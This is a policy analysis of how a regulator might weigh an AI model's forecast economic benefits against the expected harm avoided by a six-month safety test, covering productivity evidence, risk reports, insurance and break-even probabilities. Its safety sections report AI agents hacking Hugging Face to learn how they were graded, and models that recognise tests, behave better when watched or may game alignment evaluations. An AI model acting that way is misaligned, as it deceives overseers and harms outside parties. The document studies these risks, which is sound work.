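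Even the lower figures may be exaggerated. METR examined seven respondents who answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts.

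Saving time on a task is also several steps removed from creating economic value. Suppose a developer spends a fifth of the week writing code, and AI makes that part three times as fast. The week's work now takes 13% less time, because the other four-fifths takes as long as before. The employer gains only if the developer does something useful with the time saved.

### Businesses

Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that gains on individual tasks do not automatically turn into measurable gains for a firm. He pointed to uneven adoption and the importance of the other investments firms have to make alongside AI.

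So far AI adoption is widespread but shallow. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at typical American firms, conducted for the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. The executives said AI had raised productivity and expected it to do so further, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The bank BMO suggests in a summary of the study that revenue is likely to catch up later. That may be true, but the developers in METR's study also perceived a gain when there was none.

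The firms' gains seem to come more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs. This is a point against Acemoglu's formula, which counts only cost savings. The same researchers explain in a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, that most adopters rent AI from other companies and have bought little equipment of their own.

In Feng Difan's *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Yicai, 2026), Furman explains why the average gain is low. He says that most firms have yet to use AI on a large scale. Others have hired people to work out how to use it but have nothing to show for this so far, which lowers their productivity. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports similarly uneven results from Goldman Sachs in March 2026. The bank could detect no meaningful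 effect on the whole economy, but it found a gain of about 30% in two uses.

### The American economy

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Both figures are correct, because the first scales a single quarter's growth up to a full year. Together they imply that growth in the previous three quarters averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%.

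The annual figure is less erratic than the 3.6%, which a lobbyist who wants faster releases will prefer. It is close to the average for the current business cycle, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put at 2.2% in March. The bureau had just raised that average from 2.0%, largely because people had worked fewer hours than it previously thought. Acemoglu forecast an effect of less than 0.1 percentage points a year. A routine revision can be bigger than that, so national productivity figures cannot confirm or refute his forecast.

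National productivity figures also reflect everything else that happened to the economy. Syverson (2026), a productivity economist, finds that productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. He doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because it began when investment in AI was still small and followed a burst of new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) compares industries and finds that those using more AI had faster productivity growth, but that this explained little of the national improvement.

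Several attempts to isolate AI's contribution have produced small positive numbers. Furman estimates that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Earlier research at the St. Louis Fed put the gain from generative AI at 1.1%, according to Fortune (2026). But Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that total factor productivity did not drive the growth of 2024 and 2025, and that by his calculation it fell in 2026. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* finds modest growth in total factor productivity alongside solid growth in output per hour, as one would expect if much of the improvement came from additional equipment.

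The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, had to infer its effect in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity, but the result depends on how they set it up. The data centre boom makes AI's effect even harder to measure, because construction counts towards GDP when it happens, whether or not the finished data centre is ever useful. For this reason, a Federal Reserve (2026) note recommends tracking growth from investment separately from any effects on productivity and jobs.

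The most thorough recent review is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement mostly has older causes. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects.

Some forecasters predicted a small effect by 2026, however, so seeing one does not mean that the forecasts were too high. In October 2023 Goldman Sachs expected AI to add no more than 0.1 percentage points a year to American growth until 2027, according to The National (2023). Over four years that is at most 0.4 points, close to Furman's estimate of what has happened. The bank expected the annual boost to reach 0.4 points by 2034. Nobody can yet check that figure or the 7% for the world.

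Acemoglu's forecast may be too low. Furman's half a point is already three-quarters of the gain that Acemoglu expected in ten years, although they measure productivity differently. Adoption also seems to be higher than Acemoglu assumed. Multiplying his first two inputs gives 4.6% of the economy's work done with AI by the end of the decade he considered. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, reports that 5.7% of American work hours already involved generative AI by mid-2025. The comparison is rough because an hour that involves AI may include only a few minutes of real help.

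### Why the discount could be too large

There is a good case that 34% is too much to take off an AI forecast, starting with how forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's best score, by June 2022, on a set of mathematics competition problems called MATH. They expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

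Progress has continued since then. Carollo and colleagues cite the recent apparent resolution of Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year. Most measurements of economic value therefore describe models that people no longer use. Developers already had better tools when METR published its first trial, and they will have better tools again by the time anyone measures the effects of today's models.

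Economic gains from a major technology also tend to arrive late. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock explain this with what they call the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit of a product. It adopts AI and moves ten of them to reorganizing the work. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%. Two years later the reorganization is complete, and the 100 employees make 120 units. The reorganization was an investment, but statisticians recorded it as ten people producing nothing. On a graph, productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, like the letter J.

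Fortune (2026) describes a similar delay with computers, which businesses spent heavily on from the 1970s to the 1990s with little improvement in efficiency before productivity took off. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI has the characteristics of past technologies that transformed whole economies, which businesses also took a long time to absorb. There are signs that productivity has started to rise where adoption is most advanced. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector, which includes software publishing, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Furman adds that even if models stopped improving today, businesses would be using only a small part of what the models can already do.

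Finally, output statistics miss much of what people get from AI for free. If someone uses a free chatbot to draft a letter instead of paying a professional $50, GDP falls by $50, although the person has the same letter and more money. Korinek and colleagues leave household use out of their model for this reason. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated that it was worth $97 billion to consumers in 2024. In METR's survey, the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, though the answers varied so much that METR considers them weak evidence.

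These arguments are strongest for decisions that affect AI as a whole, such as whether to create a permanent licensing system. For those decisions, a regulator should apply little or no forecast discount. The arguments are weaker for one company's forecast about one model.

The track record of AI capability forecasts doesn't show how accurate forecasts of economic benefit are. Forecasters were too pessimistic about AI's progress on mathematics problems at about the same time as the METR developers were too optimistic about AI's effect on their own work. Mihov gives the example of radiology, where people correctly predicted that AI would learn to read medical scans but wrongly predicted that this would make radiologists useless. Hospitals now want more radiologists because each can handle far more images. A company with a finished model can also test the model's capability directly, so the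 remaining uncertainty is about adoption and value.

The J-curve can even reduce the cost of a short delay. In the invented case the model's value starts to grow on the day of release. Suppose instead that customers spend the first year reorganizing, and the same growth begins only after that. The successor still arrives two years after the original release date, so the model has one productive year if the company releases it now and half a year if the regulator orders the test:

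- Release now: 10 × 1² = $10 billion
- Release after the test: 10 × 0.5² = $2.5 billion

The difference is $7.5 billion, and subtracting the 40% that the previous model supplies leaves $4.5 billion instead of $10.5 billion. The analyst should not also deduct the full 34%, because the railway shortfall already includes passengers who were slow to arrive. The cost would again be higher if part of the customers' lost preparation time carried over to the successor. A company that relies on the J-curve should also say when the climb will begin. Without a date, the company could always explain disappointing results as the bottom of the J, just as supporters of electronic health records could always blame poor implementation.

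Measured results should include the value of free services. An analyst who compared a forecast of welfare with a later change in GDP would miss much of that value and get an outcome ratio that was too low. The company's claim needs no upward adjustment for free services, because the $100 billion a year in the invented case is a welfare gain that already includes them.

### Revising the discount

None of this evidence provides a better starting point for the invented case than the rail ratio of 0.66. METR's first trial shows that a result can even be the opposite of the forecast, but it tested developers' expectations about their own work and not a company's claim. The national figures are too broad to test a forecast for one product. What the regulator can do is decide now how it will change the discount when better evidence arrives. A simple rule is

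revised ratio = (6 × 0.66 + *n* × AI average) ÷ (6 + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of AI forecasts that have reached their date, and the AI average is the mean of their outcome ratios. The number 6 gives the entire rail record as much weight as six AI results. The weight is this low because even a perfect record of railways is only indirect evidence about AI.

It comes from the same reasoning as the shrinkage formula. The analyst divides the variance of outcome ratios among projects of one type by the variance of the averages across types. The invented class of ten projects used earlier has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the averages for the eight types of infrastructure have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Squaring these gives variances of 0.25 and 0.04, and a ratio of roughly 6. If different technologies had much more similar records, the railways would deserve more weight.

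The rule would change the invented case as follows:

| Completed AI forecasts | Their average outcome ratio | Revised ratio | Forecast discount | Corrected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | 0.66 | 34% | $6.9 billion |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 47% | $5.6 billion |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 22% | $8.2 billion |
| 24 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 55% | $4.7 billion |
| 24 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 15% | $8.9 billion |

A result should count only if the company recorded the forecast, with a date, before release, and somebody later measured the same quantity and compared it with a credible estimate of what would have happened without the model. The regulator should include every forecast that meets these conditions, because companies will be more eager to report successes than failures. Forecasts that rest on the same assumption about adoption should count for less than the same number of independent forecasts.

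These conditions exclude most of the evidence that people quote. Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon have a public $400 bet on how fast American productivity will grow this decade, as Marketplace (2025) reports. An official statistic will settle the bet on a set date, but Brynjolfsson could win because of the pandemic's effects rather than AI. METR's respondents predicted that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027. If METR asks them again and they answer 2.5, that will show only that their opinions changed as they expected.

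News about capability or adoption should change the forecast but not the discount. If customers adopt the model twice as fast as the company assumed, the company can submit a higher forecast, and the analyst will apply the same discount to it. Lowering the discount as well would credit the company twice for the same news.

None of the trials and surveys described here pairs an AI company's dated forecast for a product with a later measurement of that product's economic value, so *n* is still zero. The discount in the invented case therefore stays at 34% and the corrected benefit at $6.9 billion. The regulator should set its revision dates in advance, for instance every six months, so that neither the company nor its critics can call for a revision just after a result they like.

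## Estimating the safety costs with equal scrutiny

An estimate of harm can be as wrong as an estimate of benefit, and the person who supplies it may have as much at stake. In the invented case, the regulator cut the company's $50 billion estimate to $6.9 billion by asking what the number measured and how similar forecasts had turned out. It should ask the same questions of anyone who says six months of testing would prevent a disaster.

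The expected harm that a precaution avoids is

chance of a fault × chance that the precaution catches it × loss if it gets through

Suppose that one model in 200 has a defect serious enough to cause major harm, such as a tendency to attack other people's computers. Suppose also that a test finds 40% of these defects in time to fix them, and that each one left unfixed causes $10 billion of harm. The test then avoids 0.005 × 0.4 × $10 billion, or $20 million, of expected harm per model.

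The loss in this formula has to be an average over every fault that gets through, including those that do no harm. If one fault in ten would lead to a $10 billion accident and the rest would do nothing, the average loss is $1 billion per fault. Using the worst case instead is the same mistake as reading McKinsey's figure for potential value as a forecast.

Like the estimate of the benefit, this estimate must also count only the difference the test makes. It must leave out faults that the company's own engineers would have found anyway, and attacks that criminals could carry out just as well with a rival's model.

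### How likely is a fault?

Past incidents are the obvious starting point for estimating safety costs. Several times in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that in the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

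AI models do cause real harm, but these incidents are hard to price. An analyst could add up the hours that the affected companies spent on the clean-up, but that would leave out the main reason people worry about the incidents, which is what they imply about future models. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend. It later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The clean-up costs the same whatever the cause, but the future risk depends on it. If a bad configuration was the whole cause, fixing it removes most of the risk. If the models will attack strangers' computers whenever that helps with a task, the fault could show up anywhere that companies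 use them.

To turn a list of incidents into a probability, an analyst also needs to know how many comparable tests passed without an incident, and whether anyone would have noticed one. A record without incidents is also weak evidence of safety. If every new model had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 36% chance that 50 releases would pass without one. It would take about 150 clean releases to reduce that chance to 5%, and by then the latest models would have little in common with the first. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

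Expert surveys cover a longer period, but the experts disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave it 3%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. Both groups had also greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so the lower number should not reassure a regulator much. Regulators cannot derive the chance of a fault in one model released this year from a forecast about extinction by 2100, so somebody has to examine the model.

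### When a low estimate depends on limited ability

The most detailed evidence about particular models comes from their developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of misalignment through a chain of claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without getting caught. Later claims are that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment in all of its behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from less pervasive kinds. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low.

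In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

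How long a low risk estimate stays valid depends on why it is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The combined risk is 0.05%. If the next model has a 30% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1.5%, thirty times as high, even though the safeguards work as well as before. A regulator can therefore accept a low estimate for one model and refuse to apply it to its successor. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

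AI models' limited capabilities have supported low estimates of their risk for some time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the "limited capabilities" of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In November 2026, METR still agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

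Like METR's first trial with software developers, a 2024 RAND exercise on biological weapons tested models that are now out of date. Carpenter and colleagues describe how teams playing terrorists planned attacks, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "concerning results" in trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons, and said the company had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models to make them.

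Outsiders can check little of this. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR got much more access for a separate study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which may be a good reason, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement, much as they do on McKinsey's for its private database of IT projects.

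### Would the test find it?

A regulator can measure the second term in the formula by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the testers find. If they find 10 out of 20, the best estimate is 50%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Testers probably find a smaller share of real faults, because people can only plant the kinds of faults they have already thought of.

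Some models can also tell when somebody is testing them and may behave better than usual. METR (2026) warned in March that this could weaken the evaluations of one Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to know whether a model that scores well on alignment tests has learned to game them. Cotra adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

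Multiplying a test's detection rate by the average cost of a fault can overstate the test's benefit, because the most dangerous faults may be the hardest to find. Suppose that half of all faults would cost $1 billion and half would cost $19 billion, for an average of $10 billion. A test that finds every small fault and no large one has a detection rate of 50%. The formula gives a benefit of 50% × $10 billion, or $5 billion, for each faulty model, but the test avoids only 50% × $1 billion, or $500 million. The analyst should therefore ask for separate detection rates for minor and serious faults.

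A safeguard that worked in a trial can also stop working later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report for readers in cybersecurity, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because of it. Anyone who relied on the filters during those months had less protection than they assumed.

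### How large would the loss be?

American insurers regularly estimate losses from events that have never happened. In 2024 the federal terrorism insurance programme asked them what they would lose if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario gave the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, so an insurer could work out which of its customers' buildings and employees the contamination would reach.

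Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, and underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate how likely and how costly each one was. The two groups would then revise their work in turns. For the calculation, they begin with a standard insurance model, in which the total loss by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

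Here *N*(*t*) is the number of events so far, and each *Z* is the loss from one event. If events happen at an average rate of λ a year, the expected total loss over *t* years is λ × *t* × the average loss per event. For example, if an event happens every 50 years on average and the average loss is $100 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, even though the loss in most years is zero.

Detail can lower an estimate as well as raise it. A vague fear that AI will bring down the power grid is hard to argue with, but a scenario that needs five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, has a probability of only about 3%. A vivid story can also make an unlikely event feel likely, which is a good reason to follow Carpenter and colleagues' advice to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters. A total built from scenarios will still leave out events that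 nobody has imagined.

Insurance premiums would be better evidence than opinions, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But most policies exclude catastrophic risks, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers. A premium also reflects only what the insurer might have to pay, so the price of a policy that pays out at most $1 billion contains almost no information about a $1 trillion loss. Trout wants governments to require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that the developers own together. The premiums for that insurance could eventually be useful for estimating the risk.

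### How often safety rules prevented what they promised

Governments have issued safety rules for decades, so the record of those rules is the closest equivalent to the railway data used to assess benefits. Resources for the Future (RFF), an environmental policy research group, compared official forecasts of the benefits of 22 regulations or requirements with the actual results. Sam Batkins reports in an article for the Cato Institute that the forecasts were at least 25% too high in ten cases, relatively accurate in six and too low in six.

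Batkins concludes that agencies generally inflate the benefits of their rules, "sometimes wildly so". RFF's numbers support a weaker claim, since most of the 22 forecasts were accurate or too low. Batkins also cites a forecast of coal-fired generating capacity as an example of unreliability, but it was only 3.5% too high, which is accurate by most forecasters' standards.

The record of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, is worse. Batkins describes a study of six OSHA rules from the 1980s and 1990s, all of which prevented fewer deaths than the agency had predicted. OSHA expected a rule on electrical work to cut deaths by 41%, saving 97 lives a year. It assumed that about 235 workers were dying each year, but the researchers put the number at 135. A 41% cut from the lower number would save only 55 lives, so OSHA's overestimate of existing deaths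 explains much of the error. OSHA also predicted that a rule on scaffolding would prevent about 42 deaths a year, but between 1996 and 2002 the annual number fell by four.

An AI regulator could easily repeat the first of these errors by overestimating how often models have faults. But these results are a poor guide to how large any correction should be. RFF's counts show how often the forecasts were too high, but not by how much on average, and OSHA was counting deaths that happen every year.

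### What the rules cost

Supporters of regulation can point to *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), which compared forecast costs with actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace rules. According to its summary, the forecasts were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Those figures match the paper's results for cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed. For total cost, the forecasts were too high for 12 rules, too low for 2 and accurate for 5, and the researchers could not classify the other 6.

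Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules achieved less than planned. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each on cutting pollution, but only 60 comply. The total cost is $12 million instead of $20 million, so the forecast was 67% too high. The agency overestimated the reduction in pollution by the same proportion, so each ton removed cost what it had expected. Anyone who cites the lower cost as good news should also mention the smaller benefit.

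Other savings were real. In the 1980s, American refrigeration relied on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nobody could yet produce one of the eventual substitutes commercially, but after 1991 most new car air conditioners used it. Early industry estimates put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide as high as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. Agencies had overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules that used prices or tradable permits. Those rules let companies find the cheapest method. Tests of AI models could also become cheaper than expected if a regulator specifies what a company must show and lets it choose how to show it.

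Simpson (2011), an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency, argues in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that results like these need not mean the forecasts were biased. The first of Simpson's two statistical reasons is that costs are probably skewed, with many cheap rules and a few very expensive ones. If nine rules cost $80 million each and the tenth costs $280 million, the average is $100 million. An agency that forecasts $100 million for every rule is right on average but too high for nine of the ten.

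The second reason is that averaging the ratios of forecasts to results can make unbiased forecasts look too high. Suppose an agency forecasts a cost of $100 million, and the actual cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million. The forecast divided by the result is then either 2 or 0.67. These average 1.33, which looks like an overestimate of a third, although the forecast is unbiased. The outcome ratios for railways and other projects avoid this problem because they divide the result by the forecast. In the same example, they would be 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.

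Simpson compared 18 forecasts with the actual results and found no statistically significant bias, but with so few cases the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Simpson's more important finding is that the forecasts were often far too high or far too low.

Skew matters even more for catastrophes. If each of 100 models has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, the correct estimate of expected harm is $5 billion per model. On average, that estimate will look too high for 99 of the models and be far too low for the other one. Critics therefore need more than a list of times when nothing happened to show that someone exaggerated a danger.

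Some critics argue that official cost estimates for AI rules are too low. California's economists estimated that a business would need 120 hours in the first year for the risk assessment required by new privacy rules. Rinehart asked three chatbots to make their own estimates as if they were compliance officers. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. For a separate rule on automated decisions, ChatGPT's highest estimate was below the state's upper figure of 360 hours. Rinehart calls all of these estimates "heroic", and the chatbots' figures are guesses, not measurements of what any business spent.

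Rinehart's comments on prices are more persuasive. The state assumed that businesses would use their own staff at $56.40 an hour, but a small company may have to hire a consultant at about $148 an hour. That change alone raises the cost of 120 hours from $6,768 to $17,760. Rinehart also cites a federal review of paperwork estimates in which one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

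In the invented case, the compliance cost would barely change a comparison measured in billions. If 100 people worked on the test for six months at $250 an hour, they would cost about $25 million, and even five times that amount would be about $125 million.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to deny

An AI company has a commercial incentive to play down the dangers of its models, and outside evaluators may feel some of the same pressure because they need the company's permission to examine those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that the evaluators held back some unflattering claims.

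An agency, on the other hand, may exaggerate a danger to win support for a rule, and a campaign group may do so to raise money. Trout's employer insures AI and would gain customers if governments made insurance compulsory, although it did not fund the research. Established firms may also want rules that hurt their competitors, as Levine warned. Harrington and colleagues give the example of du Pont, which owned patents on promising substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals and may have seen the ban on those chemicals as a chance to sell the substitutes.

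A warning is more credible if the person giving it loses something by doing so. Amodei makes this argument for Anthropic, pointing out that it has supported regulation and restricted its models at considerable commercial cost. He acknowledges that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision.

The selection effect applies to harm estimates too. If a company evaluates several versions of a model and releases the one that looks safest, that version will on average be riskier than its evaluation suggests.

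### From a 2% chance to $10 billion

In the invented case, suppose that independent evaluators put the chance of a serious fault at 2%. The six-month test would find half of such faults in time to fix them, and a fault that gets through would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected harm that the delay avoids is

2% × 50% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

At $10 million per statistical life, a $1 trillion loss is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. The $10 billion figure is based on three simplifying assumptions: the test finds minor and serious faults equally well, the company's own checks would have missed everything it finds, and nobody could do the same damage with another model. If 30% of the damage would happen anyway through a rival's model, the figure would fall to $7 billion.

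The estimate should stay at $10 billion until somebody has better evidence for one of its three inputs. Taking 34% off this figure as well, to treat both sides alike, would leave $6.6 billion, but that discount comes from railway forecasts, which have no bearing on how often AI models have faults.

The estimate of harm avoided is much less certain than the estimate of the benefit. If the 50% came from finding 10 of 20 planted faults, the plausible range for that input alone would put the harm avoided between $5.4 billion and $14.6 billion. The 2% could be off by more. Two groups of experts might disagree about it by a factor of eight, as the two groups in the 2022 tournament did about extinction. If 2% were the geometric midpoint of their estimates, the harm avoided would be about $3.5 billion using the lower estimate and $28 billion using the higher one.

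## Comparing the benefit with a large, uncertain harm

In the invented case, the six-month test would avoid $10 billion of expected harm, and the delay would cost $6.9 billion in benefits. On those figures, the regulator should order the test, for an expected net gain of $3.1 billion. But the $10 billion depends heavily on the estimated 2% chance of a serious fault. To rely less on that estimate, the regulator can calculate how much the test would have to reduce the chance of a disaster to be worth the delay.

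### The break-even probability

A precaution is worth its cost if the reduction in the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the benefit that people give up. Dividing that benefit by the loss gives the *break-even probability*, the reduction at which the precaution is worth exactly what it costs:

break-even probability = incremental benefit ÷ loss

For a loss of $1 trillion, the invented case gives these results:

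| What the delay costs | Break-even probability | Is a 1% reduction enough? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (the company's claim) | 5% | No |
| $10.5 billion (the incremental benefit) | 1.05% | No |
| $6.9 billion (after the forecast discount) | 0.69% | Yes |

The test would find half of the serious faults, which would cut the chance of the loss from 2% to 1%. The regulator should order the test if it applies the forecast discount, and allow the release if it doesn't.

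The discount reverses the decision only because the 1% reduction falls between 0.69% and 1.05%. With or without the discount, immediate release would be better if the test reduced the chance of the loss by 0.5%, and the test would be better if it reduced the chance by 2%. For any reduction between 1.05% and 5%, the earlier correction from $50 billion to $10.5 billion reverses the decision.

Experts' estimates of the risk can easily differ by more than this narrow range. With the eightfold disagreement described earlier, one group would put the chance of a serious fault at 0.7% and the other at 5.7%, so the test would reduce the chance of the loss by about 0.35 or 2.8 percentage points, respectively. A regulator who trusts the lower estimate should allow the release even if the delay costs only $6.9 billion, and one who trusts the higher estimate should order the test even if the delay costs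 $10.5 billion. The forecast discount doesn't change either decision.

If the regulator finds the two groups equally credible, it should use the ordinary average of their estimates, 3.2%. The test would then reduce the chance of the loss by 1.6 percentage points, which is enough to justify the delay even without discounting the forecast. The geometric midpoint of 2% understates the expected harm because the higher estimate is much further from it than the lower one is.

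People may also mistakenly compare the break-even probability with the total chance of disaster, rather than with how much the test would reduce it. If the chance of disaster is 2% and the test would find only a quarter of the faults, it would reduce that chance by 0.5 percentage points, which is less than the 0.69 needed to justify the delay.

### Losses too large for a price

Economists infer the value of a statistical life from the choices people make about small risks. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2012), for example, estimated what used-car buyers would pay for air bags, using the spread of air bags in American cars, which federal rules tied to the model year. It put the median value of a statistical life between $7 million and $13 million, but the estimates were imprecise. A sizable share of buyers placed a negative value on air bags, probably because they distrusted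 the technology.

A value of life based on small risks does not apply to large ones. Someone may pay $1,000 to avoid a 0.01% chance of death, but very few people could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Even a 1% risk is hard to value this way, because the payment would be $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual output per person of about $85,000.

The method gives absurdly precise answers when the possible loss is human extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) counts a 0.1% reduction in the chance of extinction as more than eight million expected lives saved. At $10 million each, those lives are worth over $80 trillion. By the same calculation, the extinction of eight billion people is a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a delay costing $6.9 billion breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by about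 one in 12 million. If the delay costs $50 billion, the company's original figure, the reduction needed is one in 1.6 million. Nobody can tell whether a safety test reduces the risk by one in 12 million, by one in 1.6 million, or not at all.

An alternative is to measure both the benefit and the harm by how much better or worse off people would be. Economists call this *utility*, and an extra $1,000 adds less of it for a rich person than for a poor one.

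### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. He asks how large a risk people should accept for that growth. His answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. Doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a half when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3.

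Jones finds that people should accept a 33% risk of extinction if γ is 1, but only 2% or less if γ is 2 or 3.

A simplified version shows where such numbers come from. Let death have a utility of zero and life at today's level of consumption a utility of 6. People should accept a one-time risk of death *d* only if

(1 − *d*) × *u*(after) > *u*(before)

so the highest risk worth accepting is

*d* = 1 − *u*(before) ÷ *u*(after)

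Set today's consumption *c* at 1. With γ at 1, utility is *u* = 6 + log *c*, where log is the natural logarithm. If consumption doubles, utility rises to 6.69, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6 ÷ 6.69, or 10.4%. With γ at 2, utility is *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, which rises only to 6.5, and the highest acceptable risk is 7.7%. The two versions agree about the value of a small pay rise today and diverge as people get richer:

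| Consumption after AI | Acceptable risk if *u* = 6 + log *c* | Acceptable risk if *u* = 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 times | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 10 times | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| 100 times | 43.4% | 14.2% |

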